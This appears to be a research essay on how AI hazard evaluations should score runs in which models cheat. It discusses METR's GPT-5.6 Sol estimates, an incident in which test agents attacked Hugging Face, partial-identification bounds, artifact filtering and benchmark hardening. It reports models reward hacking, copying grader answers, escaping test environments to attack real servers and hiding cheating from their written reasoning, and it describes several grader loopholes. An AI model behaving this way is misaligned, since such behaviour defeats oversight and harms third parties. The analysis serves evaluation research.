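
One commenter on the investigation argues that ExploitGym was itself a significant cause, because models are told to hack and many are then given tasks they cannot pass, and that testers should retire it. The causal claim is only an inference from the published account. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model themselves, and neither they nor OpenAI report repeating the evaluation without the unsolvable tasks or with a different scoring rule.

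Dropping the rule would probably have kept many agents away from Hugging Face, but the score would have been worthless because they could have submitted calculated flags and stopped. Giving agents an acceptable way to fail seems more promising. OpenAI says it is now training its models to identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely, and rewarding them when they do.

### Able and inclined

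An agent that breaks out of a test shows that it was able to do so and that, in those conditions, it was inclined to. An agent that stays inside may lack either the ability or the inclination. The chance that a model causes harm without anyone asking it to is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds | it tries).

AISI's cheating rates estimate the first for attempts to get around a test. ExploitGym, which tells models to attack, is mostly about the second.

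A model's inclination can change a great deal while its ability stays the same. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software that come with its products. A model is just as able to break in under those instructions, and someone who stole its weights could leave the instructions out.

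Instructions don't always help, either. METR tested four different added instructions on one of o3's tasks, with 20 attempts for each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still tried to cheat in 14 of the 20 attempts. It seemed to understand what people wanted. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably judged its shortcuts acceptable.

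The agents in the Hugging Face incident also often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. That agent may have been as capable as those that did, so testers would be wrong to count its restraint as a lack of ability.

Inclination is also hard to measure. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was unreliable too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

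A model's own inclination matters less for misuse, because the attacker tells it what to do and can try to get around any refusals. A hazard evaluation of what a model could do for an attacker should therefore count a difficult break-out as evidence of ability, whatever made the model attempt it. For harm that nobody asked for, the chance that a model attempts it and the chance that it succeeds both matter, and a low inclination may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have left seven. A single agent found the exposed credentials that the others used, and the next day it found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

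## How the treatment of shortcuts changes the estimate

When testers find that a model passed a task by a shortcut, they can score the run as a failure, score it as a success, or leave it out. The choice often makes little difference, but in June 2026 it changed METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

### What a time horizon measures

METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

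Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, takes eight hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Every model then attempted every task about eight times.

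The researchers convert each attempt into a success or a failure and fit a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is 50%. If *β* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

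These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons are imprecise even when no model cheats. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if METR's human times were all off by the typical difference in speed between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double from one generation of models to the next changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

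Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get barely any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

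METR now runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have cheated, human reviewers check them, and METR scores the confirmed cases as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also published what happened under the two other rules:

| How METR counted runs that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
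| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, and 11.3 hours would make GPT-5.6 Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos. So the same runs could make GPT-5.6 Sol look fairly ordinary or far ahead of every other model.

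METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with that scaffolding, so the result depended heavily on which runs the reviewers caught and how they scored them. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Excluding such runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes produced an estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements from these tasks unreliable. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

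METR judged the risk from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

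This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a sound measurement would have been. The developer supplied the benchmark scores, and cheating can inflate those too unless somebody checks. The trend predicts how a typical new model will perform, so it can't reveal a model that departs from the trend, which is what hazard evaluators most need to catch.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, relying primarily on one research task and information from Anthropic.

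### What a run that cheated leaves unknown

A small example shows why the three estimates differ. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two as intended, passes four by cheating and fails four. If the testers count the cheating runs as failures, its success rate is 2/10, or 20%. If they leave those runs out, it is 2/6, or 33%. If they count them as successes, it is 6/10, or 60%.

The testers want to know how many of the ten tasks the model could have solved as intended. For six of them they have an answer. For the other four they don't, because the model took the shortcut and never had to show whether it could manage without one. Let *q* be the share of those four that it would have solved if the shortcut had not existed. Its real success rate is then

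(2 + 4*q*)/10.

Scoring the cheating runs as failures amounts to assuming that *q* is 0, and scoring them as successes amounts to assuming that it is 1. Leaving them out gives the same estimate as assuming that *q* is one third, the model's success rate on the other six tasks.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve, which would make *q* lower. Some tasks, including an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets, have no intended solution, so *q* is 0 for them. But a model may also cheat because the shortcut is quicker, even when it could solve the task without it. In that case, a tester who always assumes that *q* is 0 will understate the model's skill.

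Statisticians have the same problem when people don't answer a survey. If 40 out of 100 people say yes, 30 say no and 30 don't reply, the share who would say yes is somewhere between 40% and 70%. A researcher can report that whole range instead of assuming that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did. This approach is called partial identification, and the econometrician Charles Manski is known for developing it.

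For a model that attempts *n* tasks, solves *s* as intended and cheats on *c*, the bounds are

*s*/*n* ≤ real success rate ≤ (*s* + *c*)/*n*.

The gap between the two estimates is *c*/*n*, the share of tasks on which the model cheated. Running more tasks of the same kind doesn't narrow it. If METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ten times as many tasks and it had cheated at the same rate, the interval around each estimate would have shrunk, but the gap would have stayed the same. To narrow the gap, testers have to find out what the model does when the shortcut is closed.

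The time horizon can magnify the disagreement. Suppose all ten tasks take a person 16 hours. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

*h* = *t*(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*),

where *p* is the success rate. With *β* at 1, success rates of 20%, 33% and 60% give horizons of 4, 8 and 24 hours. With a flatter curve, where *β* is 0.5, the horizons are 1, 4 and 36 hours. The highest success rate is three times the lowest, but the longest horizon is 36 times the shortest.

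These figures only illustrate the effect, because a real evaluation also includes shorter tasks, which help determine the curve's slope. For the same reason, the bounds on success rates apply only roughly to a horizon estimated from a fitted curve. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that most affect where its curve crosses 50%. When METR counted those runs as successes, the crossing point was far beyond the task lengths METR could measure reliably.

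### Which count supports which conclusion

An evaluator who wants a lower bound on a model's capability should count only the intended solutions. In the example, the model demonstrably solved two of the ten tasks, and a higher count would require guessing about the four shortcut runs.

This floor is too high if evaluators miss any shortcuts, because an undetected shortcut counts as an intended solution. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a language model to monitor 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. The same monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models, which is encouraging if new ways of cheating resemble the old ones.

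An evaluator who wants to set an upper limit on a model's capability should count cheating runs as successes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was about 2 hours 45 minutes when its 14 cheating runs were counted as failures and 3 hours 48 minutes when they were counted as successes. METR then made a still more cautious estimate by also removing seven tasks on which it had found signs that the model was failing unfairly. This raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR said "still seems far from concerning".

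METR was concerned about models that speed up AI research more than tenfold, or that acquire resources and survive without human help. It considered a time horizon of 20 hours too short for either. Every estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below that limit, so METR did not have to decide how to score cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only the estimate that counts cheating as failure is below 20 hours. METR did not apply the same limit to that model, but if it had, the conclusion would have depended on how cheating was scored.

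A low ceiling doesn't prove that a model is safe, because it allows for only one kind of missing information. In the example, it treats the four failed tasks as beyond the model's ability. But the model may have refused, deliberately underperformed, or given up early, as DeepSeek and MiMo did on ExploitBench. The tasks may also be faulty. Removing METR's seven problem tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 28%, even with the cheating runs counted as failures.

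The ceiling also applies only to the tasks and resources in the test. An attacker might have better scaffolding, more attempts or easier targets. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared any techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance and had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. METR did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances, so its conclusion that the risk was low depends partly on their accuracy.

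If capability means causing a harmful outcome, a break-in through an unassigned flaw, which ExploitGym's flag count includes, shows that the model can break into that target, so it belongs in both the floor and the ceiling. A copied flag doesn't show whether the model could have broken in, so that run stays unknown under either definition. Testers who apply one rule to all "cheating" will therefore misclassify one of these cases.

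### How the cost of errors enters

Bounds show what the data allow, but a developer or regulator still has to decide what to do. Let *p* now be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. If they act, for example by delaying its release, and the model is harmless, the false alarm costs *c*_false. If they do nothing and the model is dangerous, the miss costs *c*_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*c*_false and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *c*_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

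*p* > *c*_false/(*c*_false + *c*_miss).

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. If a delay would cost $10 million and a miss would do $90 million of damage, the threshold falls to 10%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 1%.

This formula assumes that safeguards would prevent all of the harm. If they would prevent only half of it, only half of *c*_miss counts in their favour, and the threshold in the $90 million example rises from 10% to about 18%.

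How bad it would be to miss a dangerous model affects how much evidence a decision-maker should demand, but not what a given result is evidence of. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and they should act if the chance is above 10%. The model then breaks into a test server in a way that is five times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. The odds that it is dangerous rise from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of about 21%, which is above the threshold for acting.

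If the model instead copies a flag from a stray file, and dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to do that, the probability that the model is dangerous stays at 5%, and the testers should not act on the result. If missing a dangerous model would do enough harm to lower the threshold for acting to 1%, they should act, but they should have done so before the test too, since 5% was already above the threshold.

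A tester might still count the copied flag as a sign of danger, to be safe, and so raise the probability from 5% to 15%. This counts the cost of a miss twice, because the low threshold already allows for it. The higher probability would lead the tester to delay the release. By the tester's own cost estimates above, delaying has an expected cost of 0.95 × $10 million, or $9.5 million, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.05 × $90 million, or $4.5 million.

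Many shortcuts are informative, but less so than a real break-in. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code, it gave some evidence that it could find weaknesses in its environment, but little that it could do the assigned programming. The same run can therefore raise the estimated risk of hacking while leaving the estimate for automated research almost unchanged.

### Whether misses are the main problem

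When CAISI and AISI write about cheating, they mainly worry that it can make evaluations overstate what models can do. The argument for caution often assumes instead that hazard evaluations mostly understate it. AISI says that cheating can, at worst, invalidate the results entirely, and cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that was significantly affected. NIST points out that scores earned through loopholes may not carry over outside the test.

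The inflation can be small, but it isn't always. For successful cheating in CAISI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, NIST gives lower bounds of 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for disabling the checks that would have failed a wrong answer. NIST also cites Scale AI, which also evaluates models and found that they did about 15% worse once it blocked their access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks and their answers are available.

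Benchmarks also appear to overstate models' abilities for reasons unrelated to cheating. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that agents rarely perform as well in real situations as on benchmarks, so it treats its estimates as rough upper bounds. It had found that models able to solve hour-long coding tasks could make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Similarly, most of ExploitGym's successful attacks failed once the researchers switched standard defences back on.

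Other problems lead to underestimates instead, such as models giving up too early on ExploitBench and faulty tasks in METR's own suite. Scoring every cheating run as a failure could add to the underestimation, especially if stronger models cheat more. NIST cites research from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that found stronger models cheated more on tasks deliberately made impossible, but AISI found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests.

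So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that hazard evaluations err low. The case for a low threshold doesn't depend on that claim, because how often an error happens is separate from how much harm it does. A history of inflated scores is a reason to lower *p* after a high score, but it doesn't make a miss any less harmful. If a missed capability could lead to a severe cyberattack and a false alarm means a few weeks' delay, a low threshold makes sense even when most errors are false alarms.

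False alarms have downsides, though, and neither CAISI nor AISI quantifies them in these warnings. OpenAI, for example, halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and added monitoring of Astra. Astra did turn out to meet the threshold, but a false alarm would have caused as much delay and extra work. Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it to find and repair flaws.

Frequent false alarms can eventually cause misses. Suppose 2 of 100 models are dangerous, and a very cautious scoring rule flags both along with 30 harmless ones. Only one alarm in 16 is real. If managers respond by ignoring half the alarms, they will on average ignore one of the two dangerous models. Bowman similarly worried that researchers' exaggerated claims of failure might lead companies to ignore their justified warnings.

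Models may also cheat less over time, which would bring the results of the three scoring methods closer together. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean models had learned to avoid detection. In that case the three estimates would agree, but all of them could be too high.

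Which error is more harmful also depends on what people use the score for. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research. If a company wants to know whether a model is good enough to check other models for dangerous behaviour, a high score is a reason to trust it with that job. An inflated score is then the more harmful error, because the company could rely on a model that misses dangerous behaviour, and the cautious choice is to count the shortcut runs as failures.

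## Which ways of removing artifacts still apply

Most existing methods for dealing with artifacts lower a model's score. Researchers wanted lower scores when they worried that GLUE exaggerated how much models understood. But a low score on a hazard evaluation can help clear a model for release, so testers have to check what a method removes besides the artifact.

### Partial-input tests

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Subject experts wrote them to cover harmless knowledge close to what a biological attack would require. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used them to test whether removing such material from the training data keeps a model from learning it. The paper found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

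The researchers therefore ran a partial-input test, much like the hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI. Three models saw the four options without the question and scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly. They removed these questions and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

Chance explains very few of the 405 questions. Three models guessing independently among four options would all be right on about 1,273 × (1/4)³ ≈ 20 questions. Even at the accuracy they achieved, they would all have been right on only about 179 if their successes had been unrelated. So the models were responding to the same things in the options, but we can't tell from the test whether those things were cues, such as length, or facts about biology.

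Picking the longest of four options is useless outside a multiple-choice test, so removing questions that reward it corrects the score. But a model might also reject three options because it knows they are false. An attacker could use that knowledge, and removing questions that can be answered this way hides it.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) raised this objection for general benchmarks in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They gave four open-weight models the answer options from three question sets without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the models clearly beat always giving the most common answer. They then had a Llama 2 model invent a question to fit the options and answer it. In a sample of 50 cases where this produced the right option, 43 of the invented questions were answerable, and 42% of those meant the same as the original. They concluded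 that inferring the question explains some of the models' success but not all of it.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) strengthens the objection. It examined how three newer models, which write out their reasoning, answered school science questions from the options alone. The models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the question. Their guesses at the question matched the original 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% when they answered wrongly. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but in this study it passed three standard checks.

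The scores in *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough test of the objection on hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed biology documents, using a stronger or a weaker filter. These models saw the whole question:

| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
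| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Removing biology documents with the strong filter lowered the score on the 405 shortcut questions by 24 points, which suggests that test-taking tricks alone were not enough to answer them. The score on the robust questions fell by 8.5 points, a smaller drop partly because it started closer to chance (25%). The strong filter removed about half of the margin above chance on both sets, while the weak filter removed about a third on the shortcut questions and half on the robust ones.

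The filtered models might simply have been less used to exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, which raised scores on the robust questions by only about two points. So much of the success on the deleted questions seems to have come from biology knowledge. But the filtered models still scored 49% and 57% on the deleted questions, so cues and general knowledge could also account for many of the correct answers.

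Testers should keep the partial-input test as a warning and report both scores, here 52.8% and 43.2%. They could also make the test more discriminating by running it on a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, such as one of the filtered models. If such a model can answer a question from the options alone, the question probably contains a real cue.

Testers can then rewrite the question instead of deleting it. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" as an example of an exothermic reaction because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, all belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. The rewritten question still tests chemistry, but picking the odd one out no longer produces the right answer.

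O'Brien and colleagues also tried hiding the options. They computed the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected for length, and counted the most likely answer as its choice. This prevents the model from comparing options and excludes only the 197 questions that make no sense without them. The filtered models scored at about chance in this format. The format could understate knowledge too, since a model may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the test's wording of it.

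### Adversarial filtering

In adversarial filtering, testers delete questions simply because a chosen model, the adversary, finds them easy. A widely used version is AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed and tested. It works as follows:

1. Train a large model on a small sample of the data, a tenth in the case of SNLI, and set that sample aside for good. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
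2. Split the remaining examples at random. Train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of predictions about it that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that they reach a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat the process on what is left until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

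On SNLI, with RoBERTa as the adversary, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues compared the result with a random selection of the same size:

| | Original SNLI | Random 92,000 | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

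The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points, so AFLite removed many artifacts. RoBERTa models trained on a more mildly filtered version of SNLI also did better on HANS than those trained on the full data. On pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% for the others.

But people's accuracy also fell by about 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete examples that are genuinely easy. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, made this a central objection. Filtering can remove all the questions that need a skill the adversary has mastered, even though that skill is part of the task. It also favors a new model that makes different mistakes from the adversary's, even if it makes just as many. Bowman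 and Dahl concluded that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of adversary matters. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions and tried 18 models as adversaries. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary, and filtering disproportionately kept questions whose labels people disagreed about.

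In a hazard evaluation, deleting the tasks that an earlier model solved can lower scores without making any model less dangerous. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and an earlier model solved 60 of them. A new model solves 55 of those 60 and 15 of the other 40, for a score of 70%. If testers delete the 60 "easy" tasks, the new model's score falls to 15/40, or 37.5%, and the earlier model's falls to zero.

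More generally, let *d* be the share of tasks deleted, *a* the new model's success rate on those tasks and *b* its success rate on the rest. The full score is *da* + (1 − *d*)*b* and the filtered score is *b*, so filtering lowers the score by

*d*(*a* − *b*).

This is positive whenever the new model does better on the tasks that the earlier model solved than on the rest. It usually will, because models tend to find the same tasks easy. The formula also applies to WMDP-Bio Robust, where *d* is 0.318 and *a* − *b* is 0.301 for the unfiltered model. Deleting the shortcut questions lowered that model's score by 9.6 points.

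AFLite remains useful for choosing training data, and testers may want a filtered set when they are looking for weaknesses in strong models. They should not compare a filtered score with a safety threshold set for the full test. A strong model's success may come from an artifact, but it may equally come from the dangerous ability they are testing for.

### Contrast sets and repaired tasks

Testers can learn more by changing a task than by deleting it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test questions, usually so that the right answer changed. In one original question, the model must judge whether two similar chow dogs are face to face in a photo. The contrast set replaces the dogs with cats, or two dogs with three, which changes the answer from true to false. A model counts as consistent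 only if it gets every version right.

The researchers did this for ten datasets, and accuracy fell by up to 25% even though they hadn't designed the edits to fool any particular model. As in Niven and Kao's balanced test, the original cues stay in place while the answer changes, so a model that relies on those cues will fail. About a week of one person's work produced 1,000 edited questions for many of the datasets.

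In an agent test, the equivalent is to block the shortcut the model used and rerun the same model with the rest of the task unchanged. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example from a set of data-processing and programming tasks. The agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for records that met certain conditions, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found the file where the grader kept the answers and copied them in two steps. When the agent could no longer access that file, it solved the task honestly.

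o3's success on the repaired task shows that its capability did not depend on the artifact. A tester who scored the first run as a failure and stopped testing would have underestimated the model.

A pass on a repaired task can also be stronger evidence than a pass on a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because experts can't write every possible variation. In a hazard evaluation, the feared ability is often just carrying out the attack. A model that takes over a repaired server resembling real ones has done that, so testers don't need to establish how well it understands servers in general.

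Failure on a repaired task is weaker evidence. A model that solves the task half the time will fail a single rerun half the time, and three in a row one time in eight. Thaman puts the cost of one run at $5 to $50 for leading commercial models, so repeating 20 suspicious passes three times each would cost $300 to $3,000. That is a small expense when deciding whether to release a model, though attacks that take days would cost more. The reruns also narrow the bounds on the model's success rate, because they supply information that the shortcut had hidden.

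The rerun should not replace the original result if real systems have the same weakness. If a model got in through an unprotected login page but failed once the testers protected that page, the model is still a threat to sites with unprotected login pages.

### Hardening the test

Hardening makes such repairs permanent, so later models never encounter the flaw. One of the two repairs that most affected scores in version 2.0 of CVE-Bench concerned attacks in which the agent has to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether something had contacted that server, so agents built on GPT-4o contacted it themselves. The new version accepts traffic only from the application. According to ddkang, this lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

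The other repair changed how attacks that slip commands into a database query are graded. The old grader looked in the database's log for a command that makes the database pause, so agents could pass by putting this command in a part of the query that never ran. They now have to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

An agent that contacts the forbidden server directly hasn't attacked anything, so its pass deserves no credit on either reading of capability. The database case is less clear-cut, because an agent that gets its own command into a query has completed part of a real attack, even if the command never runs. The old grader gave this full credit and the new one gives none. Partial credit, as in ExploitBench, would record that the agent completed part of the attack.

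One of the smaller repairs in version 2.0 would be a mistake if the aim were to measure harm. One target, the program LoLLMS, has several known flaws in the same version. To make results reproducible, the test's developers restricted some of the program's functions so that agents could not solve all the LoLLMS tasks at once. This makes sense for measuring skill at exploiting each flaw, but anyone who runs that version outside the test is exposed to all the flaws at once.

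*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the checklist that guided the repairs and reports that applying it to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%. It also reports that faults in agent benchmarks can make scores too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms. A tester who looks only for loopholes will therefore miss the faults that make scores too low.

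The unrepaired version remained in use. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a 90% score for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, published in February 2026. That score alone can't show how many passes used loopholes that the later version had closed.

The best evidence that hardening need not hide ability comes from Thaman's benchmark, which covers 13 models. In the ordinary version, which resembles common practice, the agent can reach grading scripts and other revealing files. In the hardened version, Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading system, randomised intermediate results and checked each step. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of correct results went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

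Thaman scored correctness and exploits separately, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit. If all the exploiting runs had produced correct results and none of the models could have succeeded without the exploit, the success rate should have fallen by almost six points, but it fell by only 0.4. Some exploits, such as made-up accuracy figures, may have failed the correctness check anyway, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the exploiting models could have succeeded without exploits.

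Closing shortcuts may also matter more when tasks are harder. o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% on the standard tasks to 19.6% on harder versions, and two Claude models that had never exploited the standard tasks exploited the harder versions in 1–2% of runs. Thaman's tasks involved ordinary data and programming work, where tampering with the grader was never part of the ability being tested. In a hacking test, though, the same protections could remove routes that testers need to know about.

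CAISI recommends several fixes that carry little of this risk, including deleting leaked solutions and preventing agents from editing the files used for scoring. SWE-bench Verified already restores its test files before grading. NIST reports that five models edited those files but gained nothing from it. Restoring the files made the scores more accurate and left the attempts visible.

Testers can also plant canaries, as Abdelnabi and colleagues propose. These are hidden random strings that an agent solving the task properly would have no reason to read. If one appears in an agent's work, the agent has reached something it wasn't supposed to, and Abdelnabi and colleagues would no longer trust its score. That is sensible for the assigned task, but a hazard evaluator should also record how the agent reached the string. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest paying for a deliberate attempt to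 break the test, for example with a budget of $10,000, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the attempt fails.

A sensible rule is to remove any shortcut that exists only because of the test, such as a stray answer file. If the shortcut also exists in real systems, testers can remove it to measure a particular skill, but they should keep a version of the test that includes it to measure harm.

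### Task rules and internet access

A tester can also prohibit a shortcut without blocking it technically. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench limited models to the information and machines provided, and warned that looking up exploits online would mean they "fail the interview". The instructions did not state that models had to use the assigned flaw. The new rules allow a model to download and inspect the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but still prohibit looking up exploit code or detailed analyses. They also require the model to use the assigned flaw, so an attempt fails if it takes the server down with a generic overload.

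Clear rules make models easier to compare, and CAISI found that they also reduced false positives in its transcript reviews. But a model that follows the rules gives up routes that an attacker would tell it to use, so its score partly reflects obedience. CAISI warns that rules forbidding legitimate strategies can make a test understate what a model could do in realistic conditions. The new CVE-Bench rules suit a test of skill at exploiting one flaw. Testers who want to measure harm need runs that leave the route open but still strictly limit which systems the agent may attack.

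Evaluators face a similar choice about internet access. CAISI now runs its programming evaluations entirely offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites, because it had seen agents use the internet in many legitimate ways, such as reading documentation and looking up the factors of large numbers. It accepts that full access may be the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities on some tasks.

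An attacker would normally have access to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 further biology questions from the abstracts of research papers, then tested their own models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models that did poorly from memory did well when given the passage. A test without sources can therefore greatly understate what a model could do with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person could use the search engine without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.

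Live access is also risky, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Testers could instead give agents a stored copy of documentation and published exploits, leave out walkthroughs of the test, and generate new flags. The agent would then have much of what an attacker can read, with no connection to real systems. Comparing its scores with and without these materials would show how much they help.

### Transcript review

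Each of these methods works better if testers know how a model passed. NIST describes CAISI's review tool, in which three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 10 for each kind of cheating they find and point to the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

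The reviewers were much more reliable on capture-the-flag tasks when they were given the intended solution, because designers hide flags in so many ways that a proper solution can look like cheating. CAISI worried more about missing a kind of cheating entirely than about false alarms, so it began with reviewers that reported too much, such as any internet search, and then narrowed the criteria.

What testers do with the findings matters more for a hazard score than how they get them. CAISI suggests discarding runs that break the rules if these are rare, and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. Both practices can erase a real attack. Testers can instead keep every run and label it by route:

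- the model caused the harmful effect by the intended route
- it caused the effect by another route
- it got the score without causing the effect
- it neither caused the effect nor got the score

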